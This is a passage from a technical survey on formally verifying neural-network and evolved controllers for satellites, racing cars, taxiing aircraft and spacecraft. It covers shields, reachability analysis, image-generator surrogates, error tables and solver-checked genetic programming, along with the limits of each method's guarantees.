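The weakest point in the satellite shields is the step from the physical satellite to the finite model. An accurate simulation may need thousands of variables, but Reed and colleagues kept three (rotation rate, wheel speed and battery charge) and divided their ranges into 100 cells. For each cell and mode, they ran the simulator 10,000 times from random conditions within the cell and estimated the transition probabilities by counting where the satellite ended up. This improved on earlier satellite shields, for which experts had chosen the probabilities by intuition.

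However, the counts are averages over each cell, while the satellite is at one point in it. Suppose one cell covers charges from 20% to 40% and a picture uses 5 percentage points. A quarter of the random starts lie below 25%, so the model gives each picture a 25% risk of taking the charge below 20%. But a satellite that enters the cell at 39% can take three pictures with no risk, and the fourth is certain to break the rule. More simulations wouldn't help, because the model doesn't track where in the cell the satellite is.

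Reed and colleagues randomised the satellite's orientation and other hidden conditions so that the next cell would depend only on the current cell and mode, as their calculation requires. This produces a single probability for each transition, but the real satellite's orientation still depends on what it did a few minutes earlier. The model can also be too pessimistic because it includes the overall speed of the wheels but not their direction, so it can't distinguish a turn that would slow them down from one that would speed them up.

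A strict shield would avoid the averaging by accounting for every outcome possible from anywhere in the cell. It would then forbid pictures throughout the 20% to 40% range. Cells this coarse probably explain why the strict method left the satellite with nothing to do.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the finite model. In a follow-up, Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, extend the guarantee to the continuous system by replacing each probability with a range. Their method has four steps:

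1. Collect examples of how the system moves from one state to the next under each action.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the next state and gives a limit on its own error.
3. For each cell and action, calculate the lowest and highest probability of reaching every other cell. These allow for the prediction error, random disturbances, and all starting points in the cell.
4. Permit only actions that keep the risk below the threshold even if the true probabilities are the worst ones within these ranges.

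In the example above, the chance that a picture takes the charge below 20% would range from 0 to 100%, depending on the starting charge, so the shield would block the picture. Cells of 5 percentage points would solve this problem, because pictures would be safe from 25% upwards and unsafe below. But dividing every cell into four along each axis multiplies the number of cells by 4 for one variable, by 64 for three, and by 4,096 for the six variables in Reed and Lahijanian's spacecraft example.

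The guarantee also requires the disturbances to have a known maximum size. Without one, a large enough disturbance would eventually push any system out of its safe region. The system's motion must also be smooth, with a known limit on how irregular it can be. Engineers can't determine that limit from the data. The examples must come from the system the shield will protect. Reed and Lahijanian tested their method on a spacecraft in a physics simulator, so their guarantee covers the simulated spacecraft.

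## Controllers that act on laser scans and camera images

The controllers in earlier sections receive a few numbers, such as distance, speed and battery charge, and engineers can define the valid inputs by giving each number a range. Ranges don't work for camera images. There are about 10^308 possible grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, and nearly all of them look like static. An attempt to prove something about all of them would almost certainly fail, because a network can output anything when it receives static. A proof about only the images a camera could take needs a definition of those images, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established mathematical model of them exists.

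Laser scans are easier, because the distance to a wall follows from geometry.

### A racing car with a laser scanner

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, studied a small racing car in a hallway with right-angled turns. A scanner on the car can measure the distance to the nearest wall in 1,081 directions. Ten times a second, a network received 21, 41 or 61 of these distances and output a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The throttle stayed constant, which gave a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

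If a wall is d metres away, the scanner measures a distance of d/cos φ along a ray at an angle φ from the shortest line to the wall. The car's position and heading therefore determine the whole scan, and the valid scans are those the formula gives for some position and heading in the hallway. The goal was to verify that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway can drive for seven seconds, through one turn, without coming within 30 cm of a wall.

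Their tool, Verisig, uses forward reachability:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible position, heading and speed.
2. Calculate the range of readings each ray could give.
3. Pass those ranges through the network to get a range of steering angles.
4. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the car could be in a tenth of a second later.
5. Repeat from step 2, 70 times in all.

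If no set comes within 30 cm of a wall, the claim is true.

### Why the sets grow

As in the docking example, the stored sets include states the car can't reach, and they can grow with every step. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and rotation is one of its causes.

Suppose the corner of a wall lies somewhere in a 10 cm square in the car's frame of reference. If the car turns by 10 degrees, the square rotates by 10 degrees relative to the car. An analysis that can only store boxes aligned with the car's axes now needs one 11.6 cm wide. After nine such turns, the true square has rotated by 90 degrees and fits its original outline again, but the stored box has grown at every turn and is now 38 cm wide, with 14 times the original area.

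Laser readings can greatly magnify small errors. If the car is 0.75 metres from a wall and its heading is uncertain by 1 degree either way, a ray pointing straight at the wall still reads 0.75 metres, but a ray 80 degrees away from it could read anything from 3.9 to 4.8 metres. Near a corner, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the analysis has to follow both possibilities separately. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays.

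Verisig limits the growth partly by how it stores the sets. It uses the program Flow\*, which describes each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error range, much like ESA's method for docking controllers. Flow\* was built for differential equations, so Verisig turns the network into differential equations too. The units in these networks use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. If a quantity g starts at 0 and changes at a rate of x(1 − g²), its value after one unit of time is exactly tanh(x). Flow\* can therefore calculate a unit's output the same way it calculates the car's motion.

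Ivanov and colleagues also divided the starting strip into slices and analysed each one separately. They began with 5 mm slices and narrowed them to 2 mm and then 1 mm if the sets still grew too much.

### Forty rays out of 1,081

The team trained 12 networks that used 21 rays, with two learning algorithms (DDPG and TD3), two network sizes, and three training runs for each combination. Verisig proved the claim for seven of them, ran out of time on four, and crashed on one. Each slice took between one and 2.4 hours on average, so a proof for one network took roughly 40 to 115 hours of processor time, although the slices could run in parallel.

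With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 slices for the smaller network, but had not finished the other two after 24 hours. It verified nothing with 61 rays. Ivanov and colleagues describe the limit as around 40 rays. Verisig spent only about a tenth of the time on the network and most of the rest on the laser geometry and the car's motion, so a much faster network verifier would have made little difference.

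Verifying a longer drive might not need a longer calculation, because every turn in the hallway is the same. If the car always finished a turn in one of the states from which the analysis of the next turn starts, the proof would cover any number of laps. Ivanov and colleagues suggest an approach of this kind but didn't try it.

### What happened in the real hallway

They then put each of the 12 networks on a real car and drove it ten times in each of two hallways with the same dimensions as the model. In one hallway, they had covered most of the reflective surfaces. A shiny surface can deflect a laser ray, and the scanner then reports that there is nothing in that direction. Adding up their results gives these totals:

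| Networks | Runs without a crash, reflective surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

In the covered hallway, the verified networks were safe in 91% of runs and the others in 90%, which doesn't support the claim by Ivanov and colleagues that verification correlated strongly with safe driving there. In the unmodified hallway, the learning algorithm mattered far more than whether a network had been verified. Two of the verified networks, both trained with DDPG, crashed in 18 of their 20 runs there.

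The crashes are consistent with the proofs, which assume that every laser reading follows the formula. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes, even those in the covered hallway, to faulty readings. When the team removed five rays near the turn in simulation, the cars crashed in much the same way. One of the two verified DDPG networks was safe in only 24% of these runs, and a verified TD3 network in 83%.

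Verifying these networks with missing rays included in the model would fail, because the networks already crash in simulation. They would need better training first, but Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that coped with the faults. The verification would also have to cover many cases, since there are 20,349 ways to choose five missing rays out of 21.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

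TaxiNet is a research neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple controller then steers using these estimates. The image can't be calculated from the aircraft's position alone, because it also depends on the light, skid marks and the gaps in the painted line.

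In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues trained a second network to act as the missing formula. They used a smaller network that does the same runway job as TaxiNet from grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. The images came from a flight simulator, taken by a camera on the wing of a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s.

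The image generator takes four numbers. Two are the aircraft's position and heading. The other two, called latent variables, stand for everything else that can change the picture, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. The team trained the generator against a second network, whose task was to distinguish the generated images from 10,000 simulator images. They then trained a simpler ReLU network to copy the generator, because verification tools could handle the simpler network.

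Joining the generator to the control network gives a single network that turns four numbers into a steering command, with the image as an internal step, and ordinary methods can verify this network. The team divided positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For every cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any values of the latent variables could produce. The team then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could be in next.

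The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive when the aircraft was near an edge and pointed outwards, where it probably has no room left to turn. It also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway within 10 degrees of straight ahead gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

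These guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. To check how well these represent the simulator's images, Katz, Corso and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each training image. Most were close, and even the worst match differed only slightly in the angle of the runway's edge. But the generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so the proof may not cover any of them. The training images also came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables by a fifth, because the generator often produced strange artefacts near the ends. This made verification easier, but the proof covers fewer images as a result.

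*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) makes the method more precise. At each step, the original method reduces the network's behaviour in a cell to a range of steering angles, which loses the connection between the aircraft's position and the steering. The newer method keeps this connection by analysing the generator, controller and motion together, for one or two steps at a time. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the original method failed to prove safety three seconds into the taxi run, while the two-step version succeeded. The proof still covers only images from the generator, not real ones.

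### Replacing the camera with measured error rates

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses Boeing's TaxiNet itself, a 24-layer network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The analysis replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong.

The team divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified its heading correctly in 67.5% of images, as left in 30.4% and as right in 2.1%. The team used these percentages in a model where each step consists of a random estimate, a steering decision and a movement to the next zone. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the centreline.

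The published model is small enough to follow by hand for two decisions. An aircraft on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, has a 26.6% chance of turning right, mostly because TaxiNet misclassifies its heading as left. Once right of centre and pointing right, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. The chance of both turns is about 1%, which would be far too high for an airliner, although the model's coarse zones make every turn a large one. PRISM does the same calculation for 30 decisions in less than a tenth of a second, and the size of the network does not affect the time.

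The percentages are estimates from a limited number of images. None of the 629 images from the far right of the taxiway led TaxiNet to report a position on the left, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the rule of thumb from the docking tests, its true rate could be as high as 0.5%. The team tried to calculate confidence intervals that account for this uncertainty, but within two hours they could do so for runs of only four steps, and only by leaving out every mistake that never occurred in the data.

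Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their result assumes representative images and conditions that don't change over time. Their model also samples each error independently, so one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. This matters a great deal for a camera, because a low sun that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next.

The assumption affects their safety mechanism too. They found patterns of activity inside the network that often accompany large errors, and used them to reject images at run time. Rejecting 18% of the images raised the accuracy for heading from 70% to 76%. The system takes another picture after each rejection and gives up after ten in a row. Ten rejections in a row almost never happen in the model, but they could happen every time if the sun is in the lens.

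### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, dealt with part of this problem by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and making a separate table for each. TaxiNet's accuracy for heading was 91% in bright images and 54% in dark ones. The team then calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline in 40 decisions, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight:

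| First 20 decisions | Last 20 decisions | Probability of straying too far (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0 |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3 |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8 |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7 |

The pooled figure is correct only if the light changes at random from one decision to the next. It is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one.

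Watson and colleagues also give a rule for journeys where the order of conditions isn't known in advance. Suppose that each stretch, bright or dark, carries at most a 1% risk for an aircraft that begins it in some set of starting states, and that an aircraft that gets through ends in the same set. Then ten stretches in any order carry a risk of at most 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. An expert still has to list the conditions and supply images of each, and the result doesn't cover any condition missing from the list, such as snow.

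The same approach works for laser scans. For a simulated version of the racing car with 21 laser rays, the worst-case probability of failure over four turns was 7% for right turns and 34% for left turns, so this car might be acceptable only on a clockwise track.

### Allowing any error up to a limit

A third approach is to assume only that the error in the camera's estimates stays within a certain limit. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, consider the most harmful error within that limit at every moment. Like Bak and Tran's search, their method works backwards from failure.

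For an aircraft p metres from the centre of a runway with edges 10 metres away, the margin is l = 10 − |p|. Let V(x, t) be the smallest margin the aircraft will have from time t until the end of the analysis if it is in state x and the errors are as harmful as possible. At the final moment, V equals l. One short step earlier, V is the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the value of V after a step with the worst possible error. As the steps get shorter, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

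min{ ∂V/∂t + min over e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e)), l(x) − V } = 0

Here e is the error, π(x + e) is the command based on the wrong estimate, and f gives the resulting motion. The aircraft stays safe if it starts in any state where V is positive.

The team based the error limits on the mistakes a taxiing network made on simulated test images. For an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the controller was safe for 20 seconds when the limits included 99.68% of those mistakes, but not when they included 99.7%. Each calculation took at most two seconds, so the team could try many versions of the controller, and found some that were still safe at 99.7%. A version that reacted too strongly to the aircraft's position overcorrected and steered it off the runway.

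Unlike the error tables, this method covers persistent errors. The guarantee holds even if the network errs in the same direction for the whole 20 seconds, as it might with the sun in the lens, provided every error stays within the limit. In the tests, 0.32% of errors exceeded that limit. If the aircraft took one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include at least one error that large. A single large error may do no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

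Lin and colleagues also considered a rover that navigates by camera at night on the Moon. The error in its position estimate can grow by up to 10 cm per second in the dark. The rover can correct the estimate by switching on its headlights, but this uses a lot of energy. Since the rover's controller is a neural network, they used α,β-CROWN to find the range of commands it could give for each state and error limit. From this they calculated how long the rover can safely drive before it needs its lights. For a conventional controller on the same task, they simulated 10,000 random sequences of errors from each state. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states found with the equation, because random errors are rarely all in the worst direction.

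The method avoids the wrapping effect because it stores a value of V at every point of a grid instead of storing a shape. In a simplified rover task, NNV, a tool that stores shapes, found an unsafe region 1.9 times as large as this method did after half a second, and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. But each extra variable multiplies the number of grid points, and six variables at 101 points per axis would need about a trillion. The numerical solution is also an approximation, so I would trust it less than a proof checked by a program such as KeYmaera X.

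### Small changes to pixels

Most verification of image networks concerns a different property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if its output stays the same, or nearly the same, whenever each pixel changes by at most a small amount ε.

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, tested this property on a Boeing network that recognises people and vehicles in an aircraft's path and flags anything else as a new kind of object. It has about 100,000 units. They checked 20 images that the network had classified correctly:

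| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring shades in an ordinary 8-bit image differ by about 0.004, so two different 8-bit images can't be within 0.001 of each other, and the proofs in the first two rows cover none besides the original. The same tool answered every query in under a second for another Boeing network, which predicts collisions during landing from eight numbers instead of an image.

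Even with a much larger ε, local robustness would be weak evidence that an aircraft will stay on the taxiway. A network that outputs "on the centreline" for every image is perfectly robust, but an aircraft steered by it can run off the taxiway. Local robustness also covers only images within ε of the chosen ones, and many pixels can change by far more than ε if the aircraft moves sideways by 20 cm or a cloud covers the sun. Finally, the property concerns the output for a single image, but whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway depends on a series of decisions.

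A controller can also be safe without a robust network. If one bad image makes the aircraft steer slightly left, the controller can correct the error when it receives the next good image. Lin and colleagues' result depends on this kind of correction.

Local robustness could still be useful as part of a larger proof. Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest combining their generator with small pixel changes. If the verifier allowed every pixel of every generated image to vary by ε, the proof would also cover real images whose pixels are all within ε of those in a generated image, which their current method does not. Kouvaros and colleagues also call for properties beyond local robustness, and note that checking the whole closed loop makes network size an even harder problem.

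### Cameras on spacecraft

A spacecraft approaching an uncooperative satellite may have only its own sensors to determine the satellite's relative position and orientation, called its pose. Engineers usually train a pose network on the ground with thousands of images made from a computer model of the target, then upload its weights to the spacecraft, according to *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025). That study generates images that show which parts of the target a network relies on. The images help engineers find a network that has learned the wrong cues, but they don't prove that a network is correct. The docking proof by Mandal and colleagues doesn't cover pose networks, because it assumes that the controller receives the exact position and velocity.

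Two methods from 2026 come closer, though neither paper reports tests on a spacecraft. Many pose networks first locate keypoints, such as the corners of a solar panel, and calculate the pose from them. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a network that locates keypoints in images of parked aircraft. For each keypoint, the network scores every pixel and selects the one with the highest score. The method encloses all the scores that a set of altered images could produce, then uses a solver to check whether any of them would put the keypoints too far from their true positions.

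Earlier methods set a separate limit on how far each keypoint could move. These limits have to be strict enough for the worst combination of movements. If all the keypoints move two pixels to the right, the target appears to have shifted only a little, but if those on the left move up and those on the right move down, it appears to have rotated. Luo and Liu set a joint limit instead, which let them verify the network in cases where separate limits were too strict. Their guarantee is still a form of local robustness, because it covers only one image, a few altered versions of it, and blends of these.

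Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, say that a rough estimate of the pose isn't enough for a safety proof, and they calculate a set of poses guaranteed to contain the true one. They don't use a trained pose network. Their method works from a black-and-white image of a flat-sided target whose shape is well known, such as the markings on a runway, and it can allow for some uncertainty in that shape. It has three steps:

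1. Before operation, it divides all possible poses into boxes. For each box, it calculates every pixel that the target could cover from any pose in the box.
2. When an image arrives, it discards each box whose pixels don't include the target in the image.
3. In the remaining boxes, it uses the positions of the target's corners to rule out more poses.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) also bases its guarantee on geometry.

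A certified set of poses would give Lin and colleagues' method a proved limit on the error, in place of the one they took from test images. For a spacecraft, the target's shape would often be available from the computer model that engineers already use for training. Lighting is likely to be the difficulty. Ladner and colleagues allow a limited number of wrong pixels but assume that no pixels along the target's edges are missing. In orbit, one side of a satellite can be in full sunlight while the other is almost completely black.

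## Evolved controllers checked by a solver

Most of the networks in earlier sections came from training that shifts the weights a little at a time, in whichever direction improves the score. Evolutionary search doesn't calculate a direction. It only compares scores:

1. Create a population of random candidates. For a network with a fixed layout, each candidate is a list of weights.
2. Fly each candidate in simulation and give it a fitness score, for example for docking quickly with little fuel.
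3. Select parents. One common way is to draw a few candidates at random and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Make new candidates by recombination, which joins parts of two parents, and by mutation, which changes part of one parent at random.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

The candidates can also be formulas or programs, which genetic programming stores as trees. The tree for 3v − d/5 has a minus sign at the top, with 3v on one branch and d/5 on the other. Mutation might replace d/5 with v × v, so the search can change a formula's form as well as its constants.

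Evolutionary methods have been applied to docking since at least 1995. In *Genetic algorithms for fuzzy control of automatic docking with a space station*, Ortega and Giron-Sierra (1995) proposed a fuzzy logic controller, which uses rules such as "if the craft is close and fast, brake hard".

### Evolved networks for docking

In 2010, Leitner, Ampatzis and Izzo reported on neural networks they had evolved for spacecraft rendezvous and docking. ESA's *On the Optimality, Adabtibility and Robustness of Neuro-controllers* describes the project. The team wanted a controller, u(x), that responds to the craft's current state. Numerical optimisation normally produces a timetable of thrusts, u(t), which does not adjust to where the craft actually is. Suppose the timetable assumes that the 12 kg craft starts 20 metres from the dock, approaching at 1 m/s, and should coast for 14 seconds and then brake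 for 12. If the craft really starts at 19 metres, it will begin braking 5 metres from the dock and hit it at about 0.4 m/s.

The team evolved the weights with PaGMO, ESA's open-source optimisation software. The first task was to reproduce the optimal approach from one fixed starting position. The next was to train for several starting positions, which the team expected to make the controller more robust but each approach less efficient.

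The evidence that these controllers work came from simulation, and ESA's account includes no proof or runtime monitor. A network evolved from a single starting position may have learned little more than a fixed schedule of actions, so a perfect approach from that position is very weak evidence that the network would succeed if it started one metre away from it.

ESA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a later ESA project in which small networks evolved in a simple simulation to move satellites into formation, which they did very precisely. The team then tested them in a separate simulator built for MIT's SPHERES satellites, and the results held up. Testing in a second simulator can show that a controller relies on a quirk of the first, but not that it relies on a simplification both share.

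*Evolutionary Neurocontrol for Spacecraft Proximity Operations* (2019) evolved both timetables and feedback controllers for spacecraft flying near each other and compared them with classical methods. Timetables are much easier to check because each one produces a single planned path that engineers can simulate in detail. This suits interplanetary flights, which operators plan on the ground. According to *Low-Thrust Mission Analysis and Global Trajectory Optimization Using Evolutionary Neurocontrol*, conventional optimisers for such flights depend heavily on a good first guess, which takes a lot of expertise to make.

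### What selection does to the evidence

Once the search ends, an evolved network with ordinary layers is a fixed set of weights, and a solver such as Marabou can check it like a trained one. But some evolutionary methods also change the wiring, adding units and connections wherever they raise the score. The resulting network may have no regular layers, so tools that expect them can't check it. Because evolution doesn't need gradients, it can also use units whose output jumps abruptly from one value to another, which a verifier may not support.

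Clean test runs are also weaker evidence when the search has used them for selection. Suppose 1,000 candidates each crash in 20% of approaches, and the fitness test consists of 20 random approaches. About 12 candidates will complete the test without a crash, and selection will favour them. The rule of thumb from the docking tests would put the failure rate of each below 15%, when it is actually 20%. The rule applies only to runs that played no part in choosing the controller.

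Testing a controller on new runs in the same simulator still won't show whether it exploits the simulator. Suppose the fitness score rewards a fast approach and penalises a collision. From 20 metres at 1 m/s, a craft that starts braking at the last possible moment, 6 metres out, arrives after 26 seconds. One that starts 6.7 metres out and brakes more gently arrives 0.7 seconds later. The first scores higher, so the search will tend to remove the safety margin. The craft still stops in time in simulation, because the thruster always delivers its full newton, but with the weaker thruster from the braking-rule example it would hit the dock.

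Training by reinforcement learning has the same weakness. But an evolutionary algorithm can include anything a program can calculate in the score, even a yes-or-no answer from a solver. Gradient training can't use such an answer directly, because a small change to the weights usually doesn't change the answer, so there is no gradient to follow.

### Evolving a formula together with its proof

In *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming* (2018), Cees Verdier and Manuel Mazo of Delft University of Technology use a solver during the search. They evolve each controller together with a certificate V. As in the docking proof, conditions on V guarantee that the system stays safe and reaches its goal. V must be at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 on the edge of the safe region. Wherever V is at most 0, it must also fall at some minimum rate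 until the system reaches its goal.

The user supplies a grammar, a list of rules for building formulas. One rule might say that an expression is either a constant times some variables or the sum of two expressions. The search then runs as follows:

1. Build a random population of pairs that follow the grammar.
2. Adjust the constants in each pair to reduce violations of the conditions at a set of sample states. This uses a second evolutionary method, CMA-ES, which only tunes numbers.
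3. If a pair meets every condition at every sample state, pass it to the solver dReal, which looks for a violation anywhere in the region.
4. Add any counterexamples to the sample states, so that later candidates must pass those too.
5. Score all the pairs. Copy the best unchanged into the next generation, and produce the rest by selection, recombination and mutation.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the solver has proved every condition for some pair, or the search reaches its limit on generations.

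For each condition, the score from the samples is 1/(1 + e), where e measures the total size of the violations. A pair with no violations scores 1, and larger violations lower the score. The solver adds another point for each condition it proves. The conditions on the start and the edge of the safe region come first, and the later ones score nothing from the samples until the earlier ones have full marks. If two pairs have the same score, the one with fewer constants ranks higher, which helps keep the formulas short.

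With evolved controllers, each counterexample changes the ranking of the whole population, and the replacement controller may be a formula of a different form. In the counterexample-guided loop for docking, each counterexample instead changed the training data for one controller and one certificate.

### Balancing a pendulum

One of their benchmarks is a pendulum that must stay upright on a moving cart. With x₁ for its angle from upright in radians, x₂ for its angular speed and u for the control input, their constants give these equations:

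ẋ₁ = x₂
ẋ₂ = 19.6 sin x₁ − 16x₂ + 4u cos x₁

The input is limited to ±6, and the computer updates it every millisecond. The pendulum starts with x₁ and x₂ each between −0.5 and 0.5, so its initial lean is at most 29 degrees. The goal is an angle within 0.25 and a speed within 1. The safe region is an angle within 2π and a speed within 10. The grammar allowed one to three linear formulas for the controller, with a rule for switching between them.

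In ten runs, the search took between 4 and 14 generations and 4.5 minutes on average. One run produced a controller with a single formula, so it never has to switch:

u = −11.0824x₁ − 13.2558x₂
V = −22.2281 + 52.1542x₁² + 13.0965x₁x₂ + 17.3873x₂²

The controller has two constants and the certificate has four. A reviewer can see that the input opposes both the lean and the speed, and can check the conditions at any state with a calculator. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, the input is −5.54, which gives an acceleration of −10.1, and V falls at about 66 per second. The largest value of V among the starting states is −1.57, at the corner where both variables are 0.5.

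The search needs a solver because random samples can miss a small violation, such as one near this corner. If a candidate had the same certificate but with −20 as its first constant, V would be 0.66 at the corner, breaking the first condition. The starting states that break it fill only about 0.03% of the square, so 100 random samples would miss all of them about 97% of the time. If the solver returns the corner as a counterexample, the candidate's score on that condition drops from 1 to 0.60, and CMA-ES can raise the score again by lowering the constant.

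dReal can handle the sine and cosine directly, without the straight-line approximations that solvers for ReLU networks often need. No method can decide every question about such formulas, so dReal sometimes reports a violation when the condition holds by a very small margin. It makes this kind of error only in the cautious direction, so a reported proof is still sound. In the later version of their method, Verdier and Mazo make the sample test slightly stricter than the real conditions, which steers the search away from these borderline cases.

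The proof also covers the time between decisions, which the docking proof left out. Verdier and Mazo predict the state after τ seconds by assuming that it keeps changing at its current rate. They allow for an error of up to ½τ²ε, where ε is a bound calculated in advance, and V has to fall for every state within that error of the prediction. For the pendulum's speed, ε is 3,200, so the error after a millisecond is at most 0.0016. With an update every ten milliseconds, the limit would be a hundred times as large, at 0.16, which is one reason they used such short intervals. They suggest a more accurate prediction as an obvious improvement.

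The guarantee applies wherever V is at most 0. This region is larger than the starting square but far smaller than the safe region, and it extends to a lean of about 38 degrees. Beyond about 51 degrees, even the full input can't hold the pendulum against gravity. The proof covers the states between the samples, so an evolved formula can't depend on gaps there. It can still depend on an error in the model, because the proof assumes that the constants in the equations are exact.

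The result is less impressive as a discovery, because an engineer could have written the forms of both the controller and its certificate and left only the constants to a program. Linear controllers for pendulums are common in control textbooks, and the certificate is a standard quadratic.

### Finding an unfamiliar form

Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, extended the method to systems that can also change abruptly, and gave the search a harder problem. A system known as the nonholonomic integrator has three state variables and two inputs:

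ẋ₁ = u₁, ẋ₂ = u₂, ẋ₃ = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁

A theorem by Roger Brockett implies that no continuous feedback formula can make this system settle at the origin. The controller only had to bring it within 0.5 of the origin along each axis, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Verdier and Mazo fixed the general form of the certificate and searched among linear, polynomial and discontinuous controllers.

Seven of ten runs succeeded. Six produced controllers that switch abruptly with the sign of x₃. The seventh found a continuous polynomial:

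u₁ = −0.524x₁ + 1.473x₂x₃
u₂ = −0.170x₂ − 5.769x₁x₃ + 1.165x₃²

Few engineers would have guessed this formula, but it is easy to verify because it has only five terms. (The inputs are also capped at ±1, and the constants above are rounded, so a proof would have to use the full ones.)

These are the cases in which the search had some choice of form:

| System | What the search could change | Runs that succeeded | Average generations | Average time |
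|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Controller and certificate | 10 of 10 | 7.6 | 4.5 minutes |
| Nonholonomic integrator | Controller; only constants in the certificate | 7 of 10 | 110 | 20 minutes |
| Electrical power converter | Certificate, which also determines the controller | 3 of 10 | 123 | About 41 minutes |

The averages for the last two systems include only successful runs. For the power converter, Verdier and Mazo had to supply part of the certificate by hand, because the starting and goal regions lay close to the edge of the safe region and a simple polynomial was unlikely to work.

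A failed run doesn't show that no solution exists. The grammar may be too narrow, or the search may have missed a solution by chance. Verdier and Mazo recommend building expert knowledge into the grammar, although the method needs less of it than methods in which the user writes the whole form in advance.

Verdier and Mazo also compare their pendulum controller with one produced by ROCS, a tool that divides the state space into cells. ROCS took 400 seconds and produced a controller with 26,340 cells, while their search took 179 seconds on average and produced a short formula. The difference in size isn't evidence for evolving the form of a controller, because they had fixed the form for this comparison and their program only tuned the constants.

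### From pendulums to spacecraft

None of Verdier and Mazo's benchmarks is a spacecraft, and the largest has three physical state variables, while docking in a plane has four. In their 2020 version, the controller acts on old measurements between updates, so the state also includes a copy of the last measurement and a timer. This turned the three-variable system into a seven-variable problem, and dReal returned no result within its 20-second limit for any candidate in a generation. Planar docking would have nine variables by the same count. Their less general 2018 method had solved the three-variable system in nine of ten runs.

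The short formula therefore removes only part of the difficulty of verifying networks. It avoids the many on-off combinations of the ReLUs, but the solver still has to search a region with one dimension for each variable.

The method can include some of the margin for error missing from the docking proof. In one test, Verdier and Mazo let an unknown disturbance change the pendulum's angular acceleration by up to 0.5 in either direction, and required V to decrease for every disturbance in that range. The search, again with a fixed form, took 24 seconds on average, compared with 12 without the disturbance. For a spacecraft, the disturbance could represent a thruster that delivers slightly too little force, provided engineers know the maximum shortfall.

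The docking certificate guaranteed arrival only within almost four months. *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) combines genetic programming with reachability analysis. Its method accepts requirements in signal temporal logic, which can include deadlines, such as "dock within ten minutes and stay below the speed limit until then."

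### Evolving programs with a model checker

Genetic programming can also produce the discrete software around a controller. Gal Katz and Peled (2008), in *Model checking-based genetic programming with an application to mutual exclusion*, used a model checker to score evolved programs. Their test problem was mutual exclusion, in which two processes share a resource. The two must never use it at the same time (a safety property), and a process that requests it must eventually get it (a liveness property).

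Katz and Peled point out that a model checker's verdict may give little information about how to correct the program. A yes-or-no verdict is also a poor fitness score, because nearly every random program fails. If all the candidates score zero, selection cannot favor any of them, and the search is no better than guessing.

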